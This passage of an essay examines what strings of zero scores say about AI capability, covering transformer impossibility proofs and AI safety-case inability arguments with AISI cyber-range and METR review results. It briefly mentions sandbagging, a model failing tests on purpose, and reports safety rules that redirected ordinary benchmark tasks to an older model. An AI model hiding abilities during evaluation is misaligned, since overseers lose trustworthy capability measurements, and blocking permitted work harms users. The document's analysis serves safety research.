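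Even with good settings, extrapolation is risky because small errors grow when researchers extend the trend to much larger models. The trend also predicts loss rather than ability, which is harder to predict. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their losses are equal. But forecasters can't tell from this which abilities will appear at a loss no model has reached.

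The calculation for groups of attempts carries over better, because it depends only on the success rate and the size of the group. If a model that scores zero on a task also failed 30,000 independent attempts at it, its success rate would probably be below 0.0001, and pass-or-fail training in groups of 16 would find a success less than once in 600 groups. The developer would have reason to try partial credit or easier related tasks first.

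## Mathematical proofs that a system cannot do a task

Training experiments cannot rule out that another method or a longer run would have ended a plateau, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. Suppose a computer picks a 128-bit key truly at random and reveals nothing about it. There are 2¹²⁸ equally likely keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so any single guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Intelligence doesn't improve these odds, because no information available to the guesser is related to the key. A billion machines, each making a billion different guesses a second for ten billion years, would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. This calculation is enough to predict, without running the benchmark, that every model would score zero on a benchmark made of such keys.

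The calculation no longer applies if the random number generator is predictable or a readable file contains a copy of the key, because the guesser then has information about the key. It also fails if the guesser has a message encrypted with the key, because they can test each guess on the message. Cryptographers still trust good ciphers in that case, but mainly because attempts to find a fast attack have failed, not because of a proof that none exists.

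Some impossibility proofs are much less useful for predicting scores. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But the proof only guarantees a failure somewhere among infinitely many cases. A program can still get many cases right, so a benchmark of 100 such questions might be easy. The random-key result is stronger because it applies to the average key.

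### Transformers that answer at once

Most impossibility proofs about language models concern the transformer, which processes text in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the model updates its numbers for every position in the text at the same time, using information from other positions. A longer text adds parallel work to each layer but doesn't add layers. If each step of a calculation needs the previous result, the model can therefore do only a limited number of steps before it answers.

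*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. The class is defined using circuits of threshold gates, which check whether at least a set number of their inputs are 1. A problem is in TC⁰ if such circuits can solve it at every input length n under two restrictions. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ), and the longest path from input to output must stay below a fixed length however large n becomes.

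The theorem assumes log precision, meaning that the number of bits in each of the network's internal values grows only with the logarithm of n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond what is practical.

TC⁰ includes sorting and multiplying long numbers, but probably not tracking a long series of shuffles. Suppose five cups stand in a row, the input lists n rearrangements of them, and the task is to find where each cup ends up. A person can update the order after each rearrangement, which takes n steps in sequence. This problem is among the hardest in the class NC¹, whose circuits may become deeper as the input grows. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer that answers without intermediate steps can track shuffles correctly at every length.

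Computer scientists widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) lists as open even the weaker claim that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal need only this weaker claim to show that such transformers cannot solve all systems of linear equations.

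At least one proof that log-precision transformers cannot do a task needs no unproved assumption. The task is computing the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is the sum of all the products that take one number from each row and each column. As Merrill and Sabharwal note, Allender proved in 1999 that this task lies outside a slightly stricter version of TC⁰. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a later theorem that places log-precision transformers inside that stricter version, so they cannot compute the permanent.

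These theorems rule out a model that solves every case at all lengths, but a model could still get most cases right. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how high the average score could go. They used random sequences drawn from the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. On long enough sequences, a transformer that answers immediately can do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60, regardless of how it was trained. A result of this kind would justify predicting that scores will stay flat across model generations. It also depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, since otherwise a circuit of fixed depth could solve every case.

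He and colleagues tested the prediction on small transformers, mostly with four layers, using sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Networks that did not write out intermediate steps did well on short sequences but no better than guessing on long ones. Adding layers raised the length at which they failed. Networks that wrote down the order after every rearrangement answered correctly at all lengths, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased these steps just before the answer.

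### How much written working is enough

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the result passes through all the layers again, so each written token allows further steps in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains from different amounts of working:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
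|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Shuffle tracking, and anything else a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one pass |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The positive results in the last two rows apply to a slightly idealised transformer, while the limits also hold for more standard designs. With enough written steps, the limit on direct answers no longer applies to any problem in P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) adds that T steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. In its experiments on combining rearrangements, accuracy without written steps mostly stayed at about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5.

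More recent work has looked for the minimum number of reasoning steps a task requires. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that any problem outside TC⁰ needs a number of steps that grows faster than log n, where n is the input length. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved stronger bounds for four tasks, including multiplication and parity (deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones). For each task, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the input length.

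The proof covers transformers with hard attention, in which each attention head (a component that looks up other positions) reads a single position instead of blending many. If such a transformer writes too few steps, some of the input bits can be fixed so that the other bits no longer affect its answer. But changing any one bit always changes the parity, so the transformer cannot compute parity with so few steps.

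Ordinary transformers blend information from many positions, so this proof doesn't apply to them. Parity lies in TC⁰, and researchers have designed transformers that solve it without writing out intermediate steps. But training rarely finds such a solution for long strings. Amiri and colleagues describe one explanation, which is that when every bit affects the answer, only very finely tuned parameters will work, and training tends not to reach them. In their own experiments, on strings of up to 500 bits, transformers succeeded when the intermediate steps gave the parity so far at least once every three bits or so.

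*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) examines both what a network can represent and what it learns in training, using a task that requires following a chain of links. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the task in one step. A single layer is enough if the model writes out intermediate steps. Training that rewards only correct final answers can produce this solution, but it needs suitable training data.

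### Long multiplication

Multiplication lies in TC⁰, so none of the TC⁰ results rules out multiplying long numbers in a single pass, but language models failed at it for years. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when it was trained to write out every step. They continued one run for 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, to see whether grokking would occur, but it did not.

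Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks because small errors compound over many steps, as in Lawsen's calculation for the Tower of Hanoi. But the argument sets no minimum error rate per step, so it limits only a model with a given error rate, and a later model may have a lower one. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that all their tasks belong to a class that transformers can express.

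A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got GPT-2 Small, a model with only 117 million parameters, to multiply long numbers without writing out the working. They first trained it to write out the full working, which took 246 tokens for two nine-digit numbers. They then deleted a few tokens at a time from the start of the working in the training examples, until only the question and answer were left.

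| Model | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, written working | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, direct answer, ordinary training | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, direct answer, working gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The table is not a fair comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-2 Small, because GPT-4 had only five examples in its prompt, while GPT-2 Small trained on 808,000 problems of each size. The important comparison is between the last two rows. Both versions of GPT-2 Small had the same architecture and answered without intermediate steps. Only their training differed, so the zeros at seven and nine digits were failures of training. Even with the new method, the model could not multiply 11-digit numbers without any intermediate steps, though it got over 70% right with some of them.

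*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) investigates why ordinary training fails. If a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, … are the digits of the two factors, numbered from the right, the total for digit k of the answer is the sum of every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the previous digit. The last digit of this total is digit k, and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the first total is 2 × 4 = 8. The second is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. The third is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

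When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the lowest digits of the answer depend on only a few products of digit pairs, and the highest digit can often be guessed from the first digits of the two numbers. The middle digits depend on at least 10 of the 16 products. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on this task in the ordinary way. It learned the three lowest digits and the highest one, but never the four in between, because its parameters had reached a local optimum, where small adjustments no longer help. A 12-layer network got stuck in the same way.

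The stuck network got about 81% of digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. It lacked most of the method, though someone who looked only at the digit score might have thought it was close to success. Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer network to predict the running total for each digit as well as the answer. It reached 99% without seeing written working.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that explanation and attributes the difficulty to the usual layout of the digits in a single line. With a two-dimensional layout, each step involves only nearby digits, and a system with 321 parameters is enough to do the multiplication. Some larger models also do better with ordinary training. Deng and colleagues list a two-billion-parameter model that answered directly and got 90% of five-digit problems right.

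Reinforcement learning can also end a series of zero scores. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), only a small share of the pre-training examples, such as 10% or 25%, included step-by-step working. When the model always chose its most likely next token, its accuracy stayed near zero throughout pre-training, then rose to 100% with reinforcement learning. In some runs, the pre-trained model already gave correct answers about as often as working appeared in its training examples, but only when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, so a test that always used the most likely token would have missed them.

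*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models fail at five-digit ones. GPT-2 Small reaches 99% accuracy on nine-digit multiplications, so the transformer architecture isn't the cause of the failure. Developers probably have little reason to train for the task, since their models can write out the working or use a calculator.

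### When a proof applies to a test

A proof supports a forecast of more zeros only if the next model belongs to the class of systems the proof covers. The TC⁰ limit gave a good reason to expect models that answered at once to fail on long shuffles, but it stopped applying when developers released reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. A model may also avoid the limit without written working. A looped transformer passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that it can match written working with one repetition per written step. Outsiders often don't know a commercial model's architecture, so they may not know whether a proof covers it.

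The test items must also be long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their limit holds only for sufficiently large inputs, and that real transformers may solve the same problems when the inputs are small. In shuffle tracking, for example, one layer can combine neighbouring pairs of rearrangements, the next can combine the results into groups of four, and so on. Seven layers could in principle handle 128 rearrangements, the longest sequence that He and colleagues used, and 30 layers could handle a billion. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a model with dozens of layers to score zero on 100-step shuffles, although the model might not learn this method in training.

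Whether a transformer can multiply numbers of every length depends on its numerical precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that if a transformer's internal values have a fixed number of bits, however long the input, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no gates for counting. Mathematicians have proved that multiplication is outside AC⁰, so no single transformer with fixed precision can multiply numbers of every length. A transformer with log precision can, if the network may also grow wider. Real models have fixed precision, but they also have a maximum input length, so neither result shows whether a particular model can multiply two 20-digit numbers.

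Limits on output and tools matter too. A reasoning model that may write only a few hundred tokens could again be unable to track thousands of shuffles. He and colleagues found that working of limited length helped open reasoning models less as the shuffle problem grew. By contrast, a model that can run code can multiply long numbers with a one-line program. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), networks that learned five-digit addition with an external memory then added thousand-digit numbers perfectly. Those networks were not transformers, but a proof about any network on its own would not cover the same network with such a tool.

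Finally, the proof has to apply to typical items on the benchmark, not only to the hardest possible ones. Such proofs exist for random shuffles but not for ordinary mathematics tests. When He and colleagues erased the working of open reasoning models on two sets of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points, so these models clearly relied on it. The drop does not prove that another model would need its working too, because nobody knows the highest score a model could reach on those problems without it.

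## Records of failure on dangerous tasks in safety cases

Developers have no mathematical proof that a language model cannot break into a company's network, so any argument that it can't has to rely mainly on tests the model has failed. They set out this argument in a safety case. The UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to keep each one up to date until they retire the system.

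In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI. In their version, a developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period, the deployment window, is below a limit such as 0.1%. Extending the window requires a new assessment. The developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability first and to need the other arguments as systems improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same prediction, since capabilities that keep growing will eventually cross a dangerous threshold.

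### The steps of an inability argument

Clymer and colleagues divide the argument into six claims:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has identified ways in which the system or its users could cause a catastrophe.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones. A system that fails them could not carry out the plans in step 1.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers have fine-tuned it to do them.
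4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the system has it.
5. The system will go on failing throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans, compared with real attackers and with the system itself.

If a developer were 95% sure of each claim, and the claims were independent, all six would hold only 74% of the time.

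*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a version for cyberattacks. The developer first separates familiar kinds of attack from new ones. Developers can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of, so for new kinds the developer promises to monitor how people use the model and to withdraw it if necessary. For familiar kinds, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target, and starts with the easiest, because a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a sophisticated one.

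The main example is a person with no security training who uses the model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are hacking puzzles. The threshold is how well an apprentice in cybersecurity does on them without the model, as measured in experiments with people. The developer then has to show that the untrained person, working with the model, scores below it.

For this argument, a proxy task must be no harder than the real attack, because a model that fails a harder task might still manage the attack. Benchmark designers usually look for tasks that current models fail. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could push testers towards tasks the model does badly on.

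The proxy task can also be much simpler than the dangerous one. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assessed a coding model against scenarios in Meta's safety framework, one of which is an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. It used knowledge questions and hacking puzzles, and acknowledged that these did not measure performance in a full corporate environment. The model had also not yet been fine-tuned for attacks. The report concluded that the overall cyber risk was "moderate" because the model did no better than other open models. That comparison is little evidence of whether any of those models could carry out the break-in.

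Step 4 is hard to establish. Clymer and colleagues prefer to fine-tune a model on human demonstrations of the task, and consider it strong evidence of inability if the model still fails. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, because that method reinforces successes and the model may never produce one. A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

### This model or the next one

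Step 3 concerns only the model under test, and the best evidence for it is that model's own failures. Failures by earlier models add little because those were different and usually weaker systems.

Goemans and colleagues give earlier models a small role. They argue that a model could keep hiding an ability during fine-tuning only if it had become much more capable very suddenly. A smooth trend across the model family is some evidence against such a jump, and one measure they suggest tracking is how well the models predict text. A series of zeros can't provide that evidence, because a model that had made the jump and was hiding it would also score zero.

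Step 5 covers the future, but only for the same model after further learning, modification or better software. Developers can keep testing after release or show a margin of safety, meaning that the model is still far from the dangerous ability. A developer that has published the model's parameters cannot withdraw the model later, so its argument has to cover whatever other people may add for as long as copies exist.

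Neither template claims that the next model will fail, but Anthropic has made a claim of that kind. According to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low and argued that this assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. The results of a British test show that a record of zeros is least reliable as evidence for claims about future models, which is also where it is most tempting to use it.

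### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

The runs below had budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

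| Model | Released | Runs | Runs that finished all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | November 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 10 | 3 |
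| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | | 10 | 6 |

(A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from a particular point in its training.)

Over about half a year, six models from two companies failed all 40 of their runs. These failures were weak evidence even about the models tested. After ten failures in ten runs, the 95% upper bound on Opus 4.6's success rate was still 26%. Pooling all 40 failures lowers the bound to 7%, but that figure describes an average over the six models, and the next model succeeded in 30% of its runs.

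The number of completed steps was a better warning. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, the most of any model before Mythos Preview. If every step is equally hard and a run ends at the first failure, a model that averages 16 steps passes each one about 95% of the time and finishes the whole chain in about 22% of runs. That estimate was probably too high for Opus 4.6, since a model with a 22% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 9% of the time. Still, Opus 4.6 averaged half the chain and was clearly not far from finishing it. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps.

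AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed it. AISI noted at the time that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first to finish both ranges.

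Both checkpoints were called "Mythos Preview", so a developer who had argued from the first one's failure that the model could not complete such an attack would have been wrong about the later one. AISI similarly noted that capability can jump without a new release. An inability argument therefore needs to specify the exact checkpoint. It also needs to specify the token budget, because models were still making progress on this range at 100 million tokens.

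Success on the range is also imperfect evidence of danger. The simulated networks have no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How long a judgement of low risk lasts

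In August 2026 Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

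METR's agreement rests on the limited capability of the models Anthropic had in July 2026, so it covers only those models, and each stronger model needs a new assessment. If Anthropic's monitoring had persuaded METR instead, some of that confidence could have carried over to a somewhat stronger model under the same monitoring.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale. Its argument about misalignment begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is a form of inability argument. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

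Tests that models fail have also become harder to find. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish quickly what the model could not do. It solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not set an upper bound on its ability. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based this view partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic. By August, according to the same commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, so they could no longer show that a model lacked that ability. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

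Sometimes the best evidence that a model cannot do a dangerous task comes after its release. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Much of it came from a small survey about how people used the model, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own later tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so in any key field.

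That silence is evidence, since many people were using Opus 4.6 and some of them would probably have noticed. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model, and no developer can have it before releasing a model.

### Re-testing and safety margins

Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors continuously check whether a safety case still holds and revoke approval if it does not. In practice, Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026, and the second covered models from February to July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and assessed models from 15 July, almost four months earlier.

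AISI's measurements suggest how much can change in that time. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in hours of expert work, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, task length grows by about 70% between 15 July and 5 November, and by about 140% in six months.

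A developer can turn a safety margin into a date in the same way. Suppose a dangerous task takes an expert 20 hours and the best model reliably handles tasks of two and a half hours. The model is three doublings short, which would take two years at the November rate but only 14 months at the February rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, so even the shorter estimate might have been too long. A cautious developer would test well before the expected date.

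Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the task and tests of its separate parts. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, so that a model still won't be dangerous if outsiders get more out of it than the testers did.

Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research serves a similar purpose, if it is low enough to leave time to respond. METR agreed in its November review that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought these models might already have crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning threshold is useful only if a model crosses it while the risk is still low.

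There is less agreement about what a developer must do when it can no longer show that its model is unable to do dangerous tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a developer whose tests no longer rule out danger may do no more than report greater concern.

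Testing at fixed intervals can't guarantee safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk from loss of control even a few months ahead. A developer who tests every new checkpoint before wider use relies less on such forecasts than one who tests twice a year.

### When the likeliest explanation is not enough

A developer could accept that a barrier is the best explanation of a record and still be wrong to rely on it. In the three-hypothesis example from the second section, the probability of a barrier after four failures was 58%, but the next model had a 24% chance of success. The sceptic in that section was 92% sure of a barrier and still gave the next model about a 5% chance of success.

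Suppose the task is dangerous and the developer is about to release the fifth model. The costs are invented. If the model can do the task and the developer releases it without safeguards, the expected harm is $500 million. Safeguards cost $20 million, including lost sales, and reduce that harm to $50 million. A test costs $2 million and detects the ability 80% of the time. If the test detects it, the developer adds the safeguards.

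With a chance p that the model has the ability, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

- rely on the record: 500p;
- test first: 2 + p(0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 500) = 2 + 156p;
- add safeguards without waiting for a test: 20 + 50p.

| Chance that the model can do the task | Rely on the record | Test first | Add safeguards at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.5m | $2.8m | $20.3m |
| 5% | $25m | $9.8m | $22.5m |
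| 24% | $120m | $39.4m | $32m |

Relying on the record is cheapest only if the chance that this particular model succeeds is below about 0.6%. The sceptic should pay for the test, despite being 92% sure that it will find nothing because of a barrier. If the chance of success is 24%, the developer should add safeguards straight away, because the test misses one capable model in five. The probability of a barrier affects these choices only by changing the model's chance of success.

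For those who object to putting a price on a catastrophe, a limit on its probability leads to a similar result. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example limit. If there is a 5% chance that the model has the ability, the developer must show that a model with the ability would have less than a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 24% chance, that figure falls to about 0.4%. The zero scores are evidence only about whether the model has the ability, so to meet either figure the developer needs evidence about safeguards or about how the model behaves.

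### The cost of treating every zero as a near miss

By the same arithmetic, relying on the record can also be the better choice. If the expected harm were $5 million instead of $500 million, relying on the record would cost $1.2 million on average at a 24% chance of success, which is less than the price of the test. In the original example, at a 5% chance of success, a developer who added safeguards at once would spend more than twice as much as one who tested first. A company that did this for every dangerous task its models had failed would waste a lot of money and might have less left for the tasks where success was close.

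Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Claude Fable 5's safety rules, for instance, redirected every ProgramBench task to an older model, although the benchmark only asks for ordinary programs. In cybersecurity, safeguards may also weaken defense, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Developers who restrict those skills too early may leave in place weaknesses that a less careful competitor's model could later exploit.

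Safety cases do not normally include these losses. Goemans and colleagues say that the acceptable level of risk should depend on a system's benefits, but they leave that judgement to someone outside the safety case. A safety case author who is accountable only for harm has little reason to treat any zero score as evidence that a system is safe.

However, not every zero calls for the same caution. Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2 as an example of a model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it was so far from any dangerous ability. Opus 4.6 would also have scored zero on The Last Ones if only full completion counted, but it got through half of the steps. Checking how far a model gets takes little extra work once the test exists, and it lets a developer save the most demanding precautions for models like Opus 4.6.
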